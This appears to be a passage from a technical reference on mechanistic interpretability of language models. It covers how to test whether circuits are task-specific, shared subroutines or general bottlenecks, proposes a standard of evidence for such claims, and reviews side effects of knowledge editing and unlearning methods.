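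Huang and colleagues give two scores and their average:

Cause = share of swaps that change the target attribute to the donor's value

Iso = share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

A reader needs the Cause and Iso scores separately, because their average can hide the difference between an intervention that changes every attribute and one that changes none. Copying a city's whole representation could give a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0, because every attribute changes. An intervention that did nothing would have a Cause of about 0 and an Iso of 1. The average is about 0.5 in both cases.

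On Llama 2 7B, with cities and other entities that weren't in the training data, replacing the whole representation had a Disentangle score of 40.5%. Sparse autoencoder features reached 48.6%, slightly less than an intervention with no effect should get. Directions that Huang and colleagues trained only to change the target attribute reached 56.5%, but they also changed other attributes. For example, swapping the directions for a city's continent changed its time zone 62% of the time. Training the directions to leave other attributes alone as well raised the score to 60.1%.

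Country and language remained hard to separate, as did latitude and longitude, for all five methods that used labelled data. Changing one attribute in a pair tended to change the other. *SAEBench* (2025), which applies these scores to sparse autoencoders, describes success as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. But one explanation for the difficulty is that the model uses a city's country to work out its language. If so, changing the country should change the language, and Iso would penalise a correct account of the model. A low Iso can therefore mean that the variables depend on each other rather than that the researcher chose the wrong directions.

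Newer models give similar results. Mueller and colleagues included three city attributes in their benchmark, with equal numbers of swaps that should and shouldn't change the answer. At the best layer, trained directions scored 84% for continent, 70% for language and 67% for country in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 77%, 66% and 61%. Swapping the whole representation scored 53–64%.

They also tried to separate two signals in the S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit, the repeated name's position and its identity. They wrote a simple model that predicts the logit difference from the two signals, then measured its squared error when they swapped one of them. Assigning three whole heads to position and one to identity worked to some extent, with errors of 2.26 for position and 2.67 for identity. Using trained directions within the heads reduced these to 1.93 and 2.19, a modest improvement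 of 15–18%. The four heads therefore carry partly separable signals.

When two tasks use the same component, one test is to change the variable for one task and measure the effect on both. If the search finds no directions that affect one task without affecting the other, the tasks may share a variable, or the search may have missed the right directions. Swaps between the tasks can then help distinguish these explanations.

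But separable variables don't rule out a bottleneck. The residual stream at the word "Paris" carries nearly all the information about the city that later layers use, so it is a bottleneck for all these questions. It can still contain a direction for the continent that a researcher can change separately.

### Subtracting a control that lacks the variable

Any foreign activation can disturb a model, whatever information it carries. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes subtracting this general effect with a control that resembles the intervention as closely as possible but does not carry the variable:

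specificity = Δ(intervention on the variable) − Δ(matched control)

Here Δ is the effect on the output. A value of 1 means the intervention moved the next-token prediction as far as changing the variable in the prompt would.

The experiments concern models' explanations of their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence attributing a particular wrong answer to an expert. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations seldom mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation that produced the explanation still used the expert's opinion.

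Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which moved the output measure by 0.194. This is weak evidence that the explanation uses the expert's choice, because the effect was still 0.189 when the donor prompt named a different option. About 97% of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the expert had chosen. In a better-aligned version that used a neutral sentence of the same length for comparison, the difference was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

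In another experiment, Eftekharizadeh erased a direction that encoded the named option. In Llama-3.2-3B, this had 0.28% of the effect of changing the option in the prompt, which was tiny but clearly larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with a similar relation to the model's activations. Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction in the same way after scrambling the labels for the named options, and erasing that direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect. The result therefore failed the standard Eftekharizadeh had set in advance, which required the upper confidence limit of this share to be below 50%.

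The size of each edit also matters, because erasing one unit-length direction may remove much more of an activation than erasing another. The edits were about the same size in the scrambled-label comparison. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the value along the fitted direction passed the standard. But that edit was about three times as large as the scrambled control's and twelve times as large as the random control's, so its size could explain the apparent specificity.

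Researchers can use the same controls for a component that two tasks share. To test whether a head passes on a number from addition to a month question, they should use a donor and a control with the same wording and answer format but different sums. Either donor would disturb the month question about equally if the head is a general bottleneck, but each should lead to a different month if the head is using a shared adder. Feucht and colleagues' swaps partly include this control, since donors with different sums led to different answers.

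A matched control can only isolate what differs between the two conditions. In Eftekharizadeh's prompts, changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion, so even a clean result couldn't separate the two effects. Scrambling the labels also changed which options the fitting procedure compared. Eftekharizadeh therefore reports a failed control as "not established". The explanation might still use the expert's opinion through activations that the experiments didn't reach.

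### Checking a role on ordinary text

All of these tests begin with one or more chosen tasks. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) instead proposed a role for one attention head, 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, and measured how much of the head's behaviour that role explained across a large sample of web text. The head is one of the negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit.

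After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for the right word, "war". McDougall and colleagues checked both steps in the head's weights. When a token was the current prediction, the head attended most strongly to that same token for 96% of the vocabulary. When the head attended to a token, that token's logit was among the ten it lowered most for 85% of the vocabulary.

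They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages and calculated

share explained = 1 − D(only the proposed role kept) / D(whole head removed)

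where D is the average change in the model's predictions, measured as KL divergence. If removing the head changed the predictions by 0.100 and keeping only the proposed role changed them by 0.023, the share would be 77%. The actual figure was 76.9%. It rose to 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where removing the head made the most difference.

A general bottleneck should do poorly on this test because no single short description would cover what it contributes. But a vague description can do well. For example, an ablation that kept "whatever the head moves from one position to another" would keep everything and explain 100%. The 76.9% is impressive because the description is narrow enough that the ablation removes a lot. Anyone who repeats the method should also report how much the description excludes.

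The test also doesn't require choosing an unrelated task. Researchers had described negative heads in IOI and "anti-induction" heads, which lower the logit of the token that an induction head would promote in repeated random sequences. Head 10.7 scored highest of all heads in GPT-2 Small on both behaviours. If someone had called it an IOI head and used random sequences as the control task, it would have seemed to fail the specificity test. Copy suppression explains both behaviours, and McDougall and colleagues warn that a component may look task-specific while following a more general pattern.

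Their explanation leaves out when and how strongly head 10.7 suppresses a token. The 76.9% figure covers only the head's direct effect on the logits. Some of the head's influence passes through the model's other main negative head, which partly compensates when head 10.7 is missing. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker examples in Pythia models, but didn't work out the mechanism there in the same detail.

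*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) extends part of this work to models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers replaced each head's output with an average and selected the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name over a repeated one. All three selected heads attended to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lowered its logit. Their average attention to that occurrence varied a good deal, at 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53. These experiments used prompts with repeated names, so they don't establish that suppression is the heads' main role on ordinary text.

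### Predictions of the four explanations

A shared subroutine and a general bottleneck can both fail C3 and have a low Iso, so a swap with matched controls is usually the best way to tell them apart.

The table gives the result to expect if only one explanation is true, but a component can fit more than one row. A failed swap also doesn't rule out a shared subroutine, because two tasks may encode the same value along different directions.

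| Explanation | Swap between tasks | Changing one task's variable | Matched control without the variable | Role on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared subroutine | The second task's answer changes as the donor's value predicts | Both tasks change in predictable ways | Has much less effect on both tasks | One narrow description covers both tasks and other uses |
| Superposed mechanisms | Values along one task's directions have little effect on the other task | One task changes and the other mostly doesn't | Has much less effect on the variable's own task; neither has much effect on the other task | Each mechanism needs its own description |
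| General bottleneck | The output shifts broadly, and donors with different values have similar effects | Many tasks change at once, with no common pattern | Has nearly the same effect | No narrow description explains much |
| Measurement artefact | Success depends on the donor, the trained directions or the kind of ablation | The separation disappears on new prompts or with another method | Reproduces the effect, or the effect disappears once the edits are equal in size | The proposed role explains little beyond the original prompts |

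## What should a claim about a reused mechanism have to show?

Swaps and matched controls can separate a shared subroutine from a general bottleneck, but researchers also need to know which tests a claim has to pass. This reference proposes a standard that nobody has tried yet. Its central rule is that the claim should determine what evidence is needed. To claim that a set of heads serves only IOI, researchers have to show that other tasks don't need those heads. If they claim instead that the heads copy a selected token, they have to show that other tasks involving copying do need them.

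### What each claim predicts

The name "IOI circuit" leaves open what a researcher is claiming. If the claim is only that 26 heads are enough to do IOI, a good faithfulness score supports it and the researcher needs no control task. Stronger claims have consequences for other tasks:

| Claim | Example | Expected effect of ablation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Only IOI uses these heads | Large on IOI, close to none elsewhere | A large effect on any other task |
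| Subroutine | These heads copy a token that earlier heads have selected | Large on tasks that need this step, small on others | A task that needs the step but survives, or one that doesn't need it but fails |
| General infrastructure | This MLP block prepares every token for later layers | Large on nearly all tasks | Several tasks that survive |

Exclusive use is the hardest claim to establish, because nobody can test every task. An easy control such as modular arithmetic does little to support it. The researcher should test the cases where the model is most likely to use the same units, including related tasks and passages of ordinary text where the units have an unusually large effect on the prediction. McDougall and colleagues' copy-suppression head could easily have seemed specific to IOI if they hadn't examined it on web text. If the search finds nothing, the researcher can report that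 the model didn't use the units on a dozen likely tasks, which is a weaker claim than exclusive use.

Failing C3 isn't enough to show that a circuit is general infrastructure, because a high score on one control task may only mean that two tasks share a step. To support the claim, the researcher should ablate the circuit's units on a wide range of tasks, show that this does more harm than ablating random units of the same kind, and say what the later layers lose.

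### What a subroutine claim should include

A subroutine claim should start from a rule that states the operation's input and output, such as "these heads attend to the token that earlier heads have selected, and raise its logit". The researcher then lists tasks that should use the operation and tasks that shouldn't, before scoring the units on any of them. Mechanistic Validity asks researchers to discuss an unexpectedly high control score, since it may mean that they have under-specified the mechanism. Listing the tasks forces them to be specific before they see the score.

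The choice of tasks matters more than their number. At least one task predicted to use the mechanism should look different from the original, such as a question about months when the original task is addition. At least one task predicted not to use it should share the original's wording or answer format. Otherwise, the units might just be responding to a certain kind of prompt.

On every task predicted to use the mechanism, ablating the units should hurt performance clearly more than ablating random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. That result would show that the units matter to those tasks, but not that they do the same thing in each. Two tasks could depend on separate signals in the same heads and produce the same scores. So the researcher also has to use the rule worked out on one task to predict the result of an intervention on another. For heads that copy, transplanting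 their output would be weak evidence because the output already contains the answer. Changing which word they attend to is a better test. If redirecting them from "Mary" to "John" changes the answer to "John" in IOI, redirecting them from "blue" to "black" should change the answer to "black" in Colored Objects.

The claim should also predict something about a compound task. Suppose the model has to give the first letter of the name of the person who receives the drink. If the heads supply the name for a later step, redirecting them from "Mary" to "John" should change the answer from "M" to "J". A failure would be less serious than on a simple task, because Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models sometimes skip the intermediate step. It would still limit how widely the researcher can apply the claim.

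Finally, the report of the experiment should state the size of the units, the method that found them and the kind of ablation, because changing any of these can make a circuit that seemed specific seem general. If a second search method finds different units, the researcher should test the same predictions on both sets.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher finds a few heads while studying IOI and claims that they copy a selected token. The researcher predicts that the model also uses them for Colored Objects and for continuing repeated sequences, but not for addition or Boolean logic. The prediction about Boolean logic is riskier than the one about addition because the answer to "true and (false or true)" appears in the prompt, so heads that copied indiscriminately might well affect it.

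The excess scores below are invented. An excess score is the share of performance lost from ablating the heads, minus the average share lost from ablating random heads. If ablating the heads removes 85% of the performance on IOI and ablating random heads removes 5% on average, the excess score is 0.8.

| Task | Prediction | Copying heads | General bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Uses the heads | 0.8 | 0.7 |
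| Colored Objects | Uses the heads | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Repeated sequences | Uses the heads | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Addition | Doesn't use them | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Boolean logic | Doesn't use them | 0.05 | 0.7 |

The specificity ratio R depends on the control task. The heads fail with Colored Objects as the control, where R is 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14, but pass easily with addition, where R is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Neither ratio measures whether the heads copy. An R of 1.14 is also hard to distinguish from the bottleneck's R of 1.

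A more useful number is the gap between the predicted users and the predicted non-users:

gap = (average excess score of users) − (average excess score of non-users)

The copying heads have a gap of 0.7 − 0.075 = 0.625. The bottleneck has the same average across the predicted users, but its gap is zero because it matters just as much to the tasks that shouldn't need it. A circuit that served only IOI, with a score of 0.8 there and zero everywhere else, would have a gap of 0.27, which is above zero even though two of the three predicted users would not depend on the circuit.

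The gap can therefore be the same even when a prediction fails, so a reader needs the separate scores too. Users that scored 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1 would also average 0.7, although the last scores no higher than addition. A safer test would require every user to score higher than every non-user, by more than the scores vary between versions of the same task. In the example, the lowest user score is 0.6 and the highest non-user score is 0.1. A fixed pass mark for the gap would be as arbitrary as C3's pass mark of 2, at least until researchers have measured the gap for some well-understood mechanisms.

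Five tasks are also too few. If the scores were unrelated to the predictions, the three predicted users would still take the top three places one time in ten. IOI shouldn't count, because the researcher found the heads on that task. Leaving it out lowers the gap to 0.575 and raises the probability of a perfect sorting by chance to one in six. With eight new tasks, four of them predicted users, that probability would be one in 70.

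### Where specificity is still the right test

Task specificity is still the right test for claims that a mechanism is used for only one task, and for interventions that must leave other behaviour unchanged. Two such interventions are knowledge editing, which changes a fact that a model has learned, usually by altering its weights, and unlearning, which removes a fact or an ability. If removing knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon also stops the model from answering questions about medicine, the intervention has done damage, even if the researcher correctly described the step that both abilities share.

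Li and Subramani found overlap among component circuits, so they conclude that editing methods that rewrite whole weight matrices may affect other behaviours that depend on the same matrices. They think this warning applies less directly to interventions on single directions in activation space.

The side effects can be severe. *ManiEdit* (2026) applied a series of edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on judging sentiment, grammar and paraphrase. With two existing methods, AnyEdit and RECT, accuracy was close to zero on all three tasks after 100 edits. Each task has only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored far better. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, which looks more like general breakdown than the loss of a shared subroutine. ManiEdit's own method kept accuracy within 1–2% of the original after 500 edits.

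*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports large losses in mathematics, sentiment and logical inference after thousands of simultaneous edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Both methods rewrite the output matrices of selected MLP blocks, and AlphaEdit is designed to protect unrelated facts. *FisherEdit* (2026) also found that AlphaEdit and RECT noticeably lowered scores on programming and difficult science questions.

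Each of these papers proposes a new method and compares it with older ones, so its authors had a reason to look for the older methods' weaknesses. Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) had less of a stake because their paper, *MedKIT*, introduced a benchmark, not a new editing method. They tested 12 ways of updating five models with cancer trial results. They too found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit disturbed unrelated facts and damaged general abilities, while methods that store the new facts separately or put them in the prompt mostly left unrelated facts unchanged.

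An edit can also be too narrow. The models in MedKIT could usually repeat the new result and recognise a paraphrase of it, but no method meaningfully improved their ability to reason with the result or recommend a treatment consistent with it. A good edit should change the model's behaviour on every task that uses the fact and on no others, so an editor needs to list both kinds of task, as does a researcher who claims to have found a subroutine.

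### Does sharing cause the damage?

These results don't show why editing does harm, since a clumsy change to the weights could damage even a model whose tasks shared nothing. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) directly tested the role of sharing in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles but varied how far biology was separated from everything else.

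To separate biology, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for it. In their training procedure, biology articles could update only these reserved parts, and the model had to process a tenth of the other articles with those parts switched off. The six models used this procedure for between 0% and 100% of their training. The researchers then made each model unlearn biology with three standard methods that did not use any information about which parts were reserved.

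They compared the models at the same amount of forgetting. With two of the methods, the least separated model lost about four times as much on other topics as the most separated models. With the third, it lost about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. Losses were larger on topics close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, than on distant ones.

This is good evidence that sharing contributes to the damage, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. But the training procedure also concentrated biology in a few places, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of less sharing and tighter localization. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they may have changed other properties of the models. They measured separation by comparing final-layer activations, which doesn't show whether the topics used the same subroutines or merely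 had similar representations.

Some editing methods already account for reuse. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes a model's stored vectors for short sequences of words, and penalises large changes to vectors that the model uses often. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. The model also kept most of its score under a simpler method that edits the same kind of vector, so the penalty may not be the main reason the score held up.

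Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, estimate one set of directions that hazardous prompts use and another that ordinary tasks use. They remove only the part of the hazardous set that is perpendicular to the ordinary one. In Qwen3-8B, their full method lowered accuracy on questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats from 62.1% to 38.9%, while the model kept 95.8% of its general performance. Unlearning across the whole network lowered accuracy to a similar 39.8%, but the model kept only 87.4% of its general performance.

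### Does finding the mechanism help to edit it?

The evidence is mixed on whether a specific circuit is the best place to make a specific edit. Hase and colleagues (2023) questioned whether causal tracing, a form of activation patching, helps researchers choose where to edit a fact. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, confirmed that edits guided by a component's effect on the output often did no better than edits to the whole model. They got better results when they first worked out what the components did.

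Guo and colleagues changed which sport language models associated with certain athletes. Earlier research had suggested that some MLP layers look up an athlete's sport, and that later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output mostly pick the later ones. An edit there can suppress the answer to one form of question while the fact remains in the model. When Guo and colleagues edited the lookup layers instead, the new facts carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. They then retrained the models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts after edits to the lookup layers, but as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. These results support requiring a claim about a reused mechanism to describe its role as well as its effect.

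Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found that even knowing exactly where a model stores facts may not help to unlearn them. They taught two models facts about fictitious authors by training only a random 10% of the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream. They then unlearned the facts by changing either those vectors or a different 10%. Across four unlearning methods, the balance between forgetting and retention was about the same for both sets. With one method in Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.619 for the trained vectors and 0.625 for the other set.

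Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a similar design. They stored invented people's personal details in known weights, then measured whether unlearning methods changed those weights more than others. A score of 1 means a method always did, and 0.5 is chance. The best existing method scored 0.515, even though it suppressed the details well. A simple method that was given the locations of those weights scored 0.915 and made the model forget the details while keeping other knowledge. After further training on other people's details, models treated this way also leaked fewer email addresses than those treated with the alternatives, but the best existing method generally protected numerical details, such as phone numbers, just as well.

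The two results conflict less than they appear to. Lee and colleagues varied only the location. Boglioni and colleagues compared methods that also differed in how they unlearned, so their comparison isolates the effect of location less cleanly, but they also tested whether the information would come back. Many different changes to the weights may hide a fact equally well, but changes made where the fact is stored may be harder to reverse.

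Causal tracing may also miss layers where editing works. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the layers that tracing identified with the layers where edits worked best. The correlation was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another, where edits worked over a much broader range of layers than tracing identified.

Fine-tuning can also move the mechanism. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, repeatedly searched for circuits while they trained two models on new tasks. The circuits changed a great deal in attention heads and much less in MLP blocks. A circuit found before fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to which weights the task will need afterwards, especially if the circuit depends on attention.

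A high specificity score for a circuit doesn't guarantee a clean edit, and a clean edit doesn't require one. Developers should therefore test the edited model on the tasks the edit should change and the tasks it should spare, then check whether further training brings the old behaviour back.

### Objections to the standard

Researchers could fit their predictions to the results. If the heads turn out to matter for Boolean logic, for example, they could decide afterwards that Boolean logic involves copying. They can guard against this by publishing a dated list of predictions or by letting someone else choose the tasks. They should still be free to revise their account. Sharkey and colleagues describe failed hypotheses as a normal part of the work, and say researchers should respond by dividing the network differently or by improving their account of what its parts do. But researchers need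 to test the revised account on new tasks, because the task that prompted the revision can't also confirm it.

Here, a mechanism plays "the same role" in two tasks if a rule fixed on one predicts the results of interventions on the other about as accurately as it did on the first. If a researcher makes the rule vague enough to fit almost anything, the list of tasks that don't use the mechanism becomes harder to defend. For example, if the heads "move information between positions", addition should need them too, because the model has to bring the two numbers together. The low score on addition would count against that description and in favour of the narrower one. Some cases will remain unclear. Merullo and colleagues' mover heads copy a name in IOI but promote "Paris" when they attend to "France", and a researcher has to say in advance whether the rule covers both.

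The standard also requires more work than a single faithfulness score. The ablations take little compute. Ablating the chosen heads and 20 random sets for comparison, on 1,000 prompts for each of five tasks, takes 105,000 runs of the model, about as many as patching every edge of GPT-2 Small separately for only three prompts. Designing good swaps and compound tasks takes much more effort, and some tasks won't have suitable prompts. A researcher who can't do all this can still make the weaker claim that the heads are enough for IOI.

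The standard of evidence can also be too low. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs. Testing a circuit only on the prompts used to find it gives little reason to expect that it will predict the network's behaviour on other inputs.

### How published audit proposals compare

Mechanistic Validity's rules for C3 are the closest published equivalent, and everything researchers report under them would be useful under the standard proposed here. The main difference is that C3 calls for a low control score whatever the claim, while a subroutine claim implies high scores on some tasks and low scores on others.

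In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) discuss how the field should check its results in general. They open with two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them hard to compare. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would keep posting replications, criticisms and negative results after a paper appears, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines.

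Their sample criteria for a circuit are that it preserves the behaviour, that changes outside it don't have the same effect, that it contains nothing unnecessary, and that the explanation still holds when the data changes. They also warn that a claim "lacks specificity" if disturbing other parts of the model changes the behaviour by a similar amount. Specificity here means that disturbing the circuit changes behaviour on the task more than disturbing other parts of the model does. A general bottleneck could meet all four criteria, because none of them requires testing a second task.

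Several of their other recommendations would strengthen a subroutine claim, including metrics chosen in advance, tests on models with random weights, and several prompt templates. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues also built a simple tool that uses a language model to assess whether a written explanation reports the right checks. When they gave it a toy account of an IOI circuit, it flagged that the account didn't mention repeating the search from different starting points. Such a tool could easily check whether a paper lists predicted users and non-users, though it couldn't evaluate whether the list was good.

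They answer some of the same objections. Some people object that standards would restrict research, and they reply that guidelines should be minimal and that researchers should drop any they can't justify. They answer the complaint that the field is too young by saying that early drafts will reveal where people disagree. They also warn that passing an audit doesn't make a study sound. That applies here too, because a researcher could meet every requirement with badly chosen tasks.

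Their most detailed example is an invented audit of a medical model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. Researchers say they have found the components responsible. The auditors check the prompts and reproduce the main results, but find that the researchers' score measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the logits of "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several of the supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect.

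That audit would detect a badly chosen score but could miss a bottleneck. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a circuit to fine-tune or prune only the relevant components when clinical guidelines change. Those developers would need to know whether the model also depends on those components to recognise a stroke, but none of the audit's nine steps tests the model on another condition.
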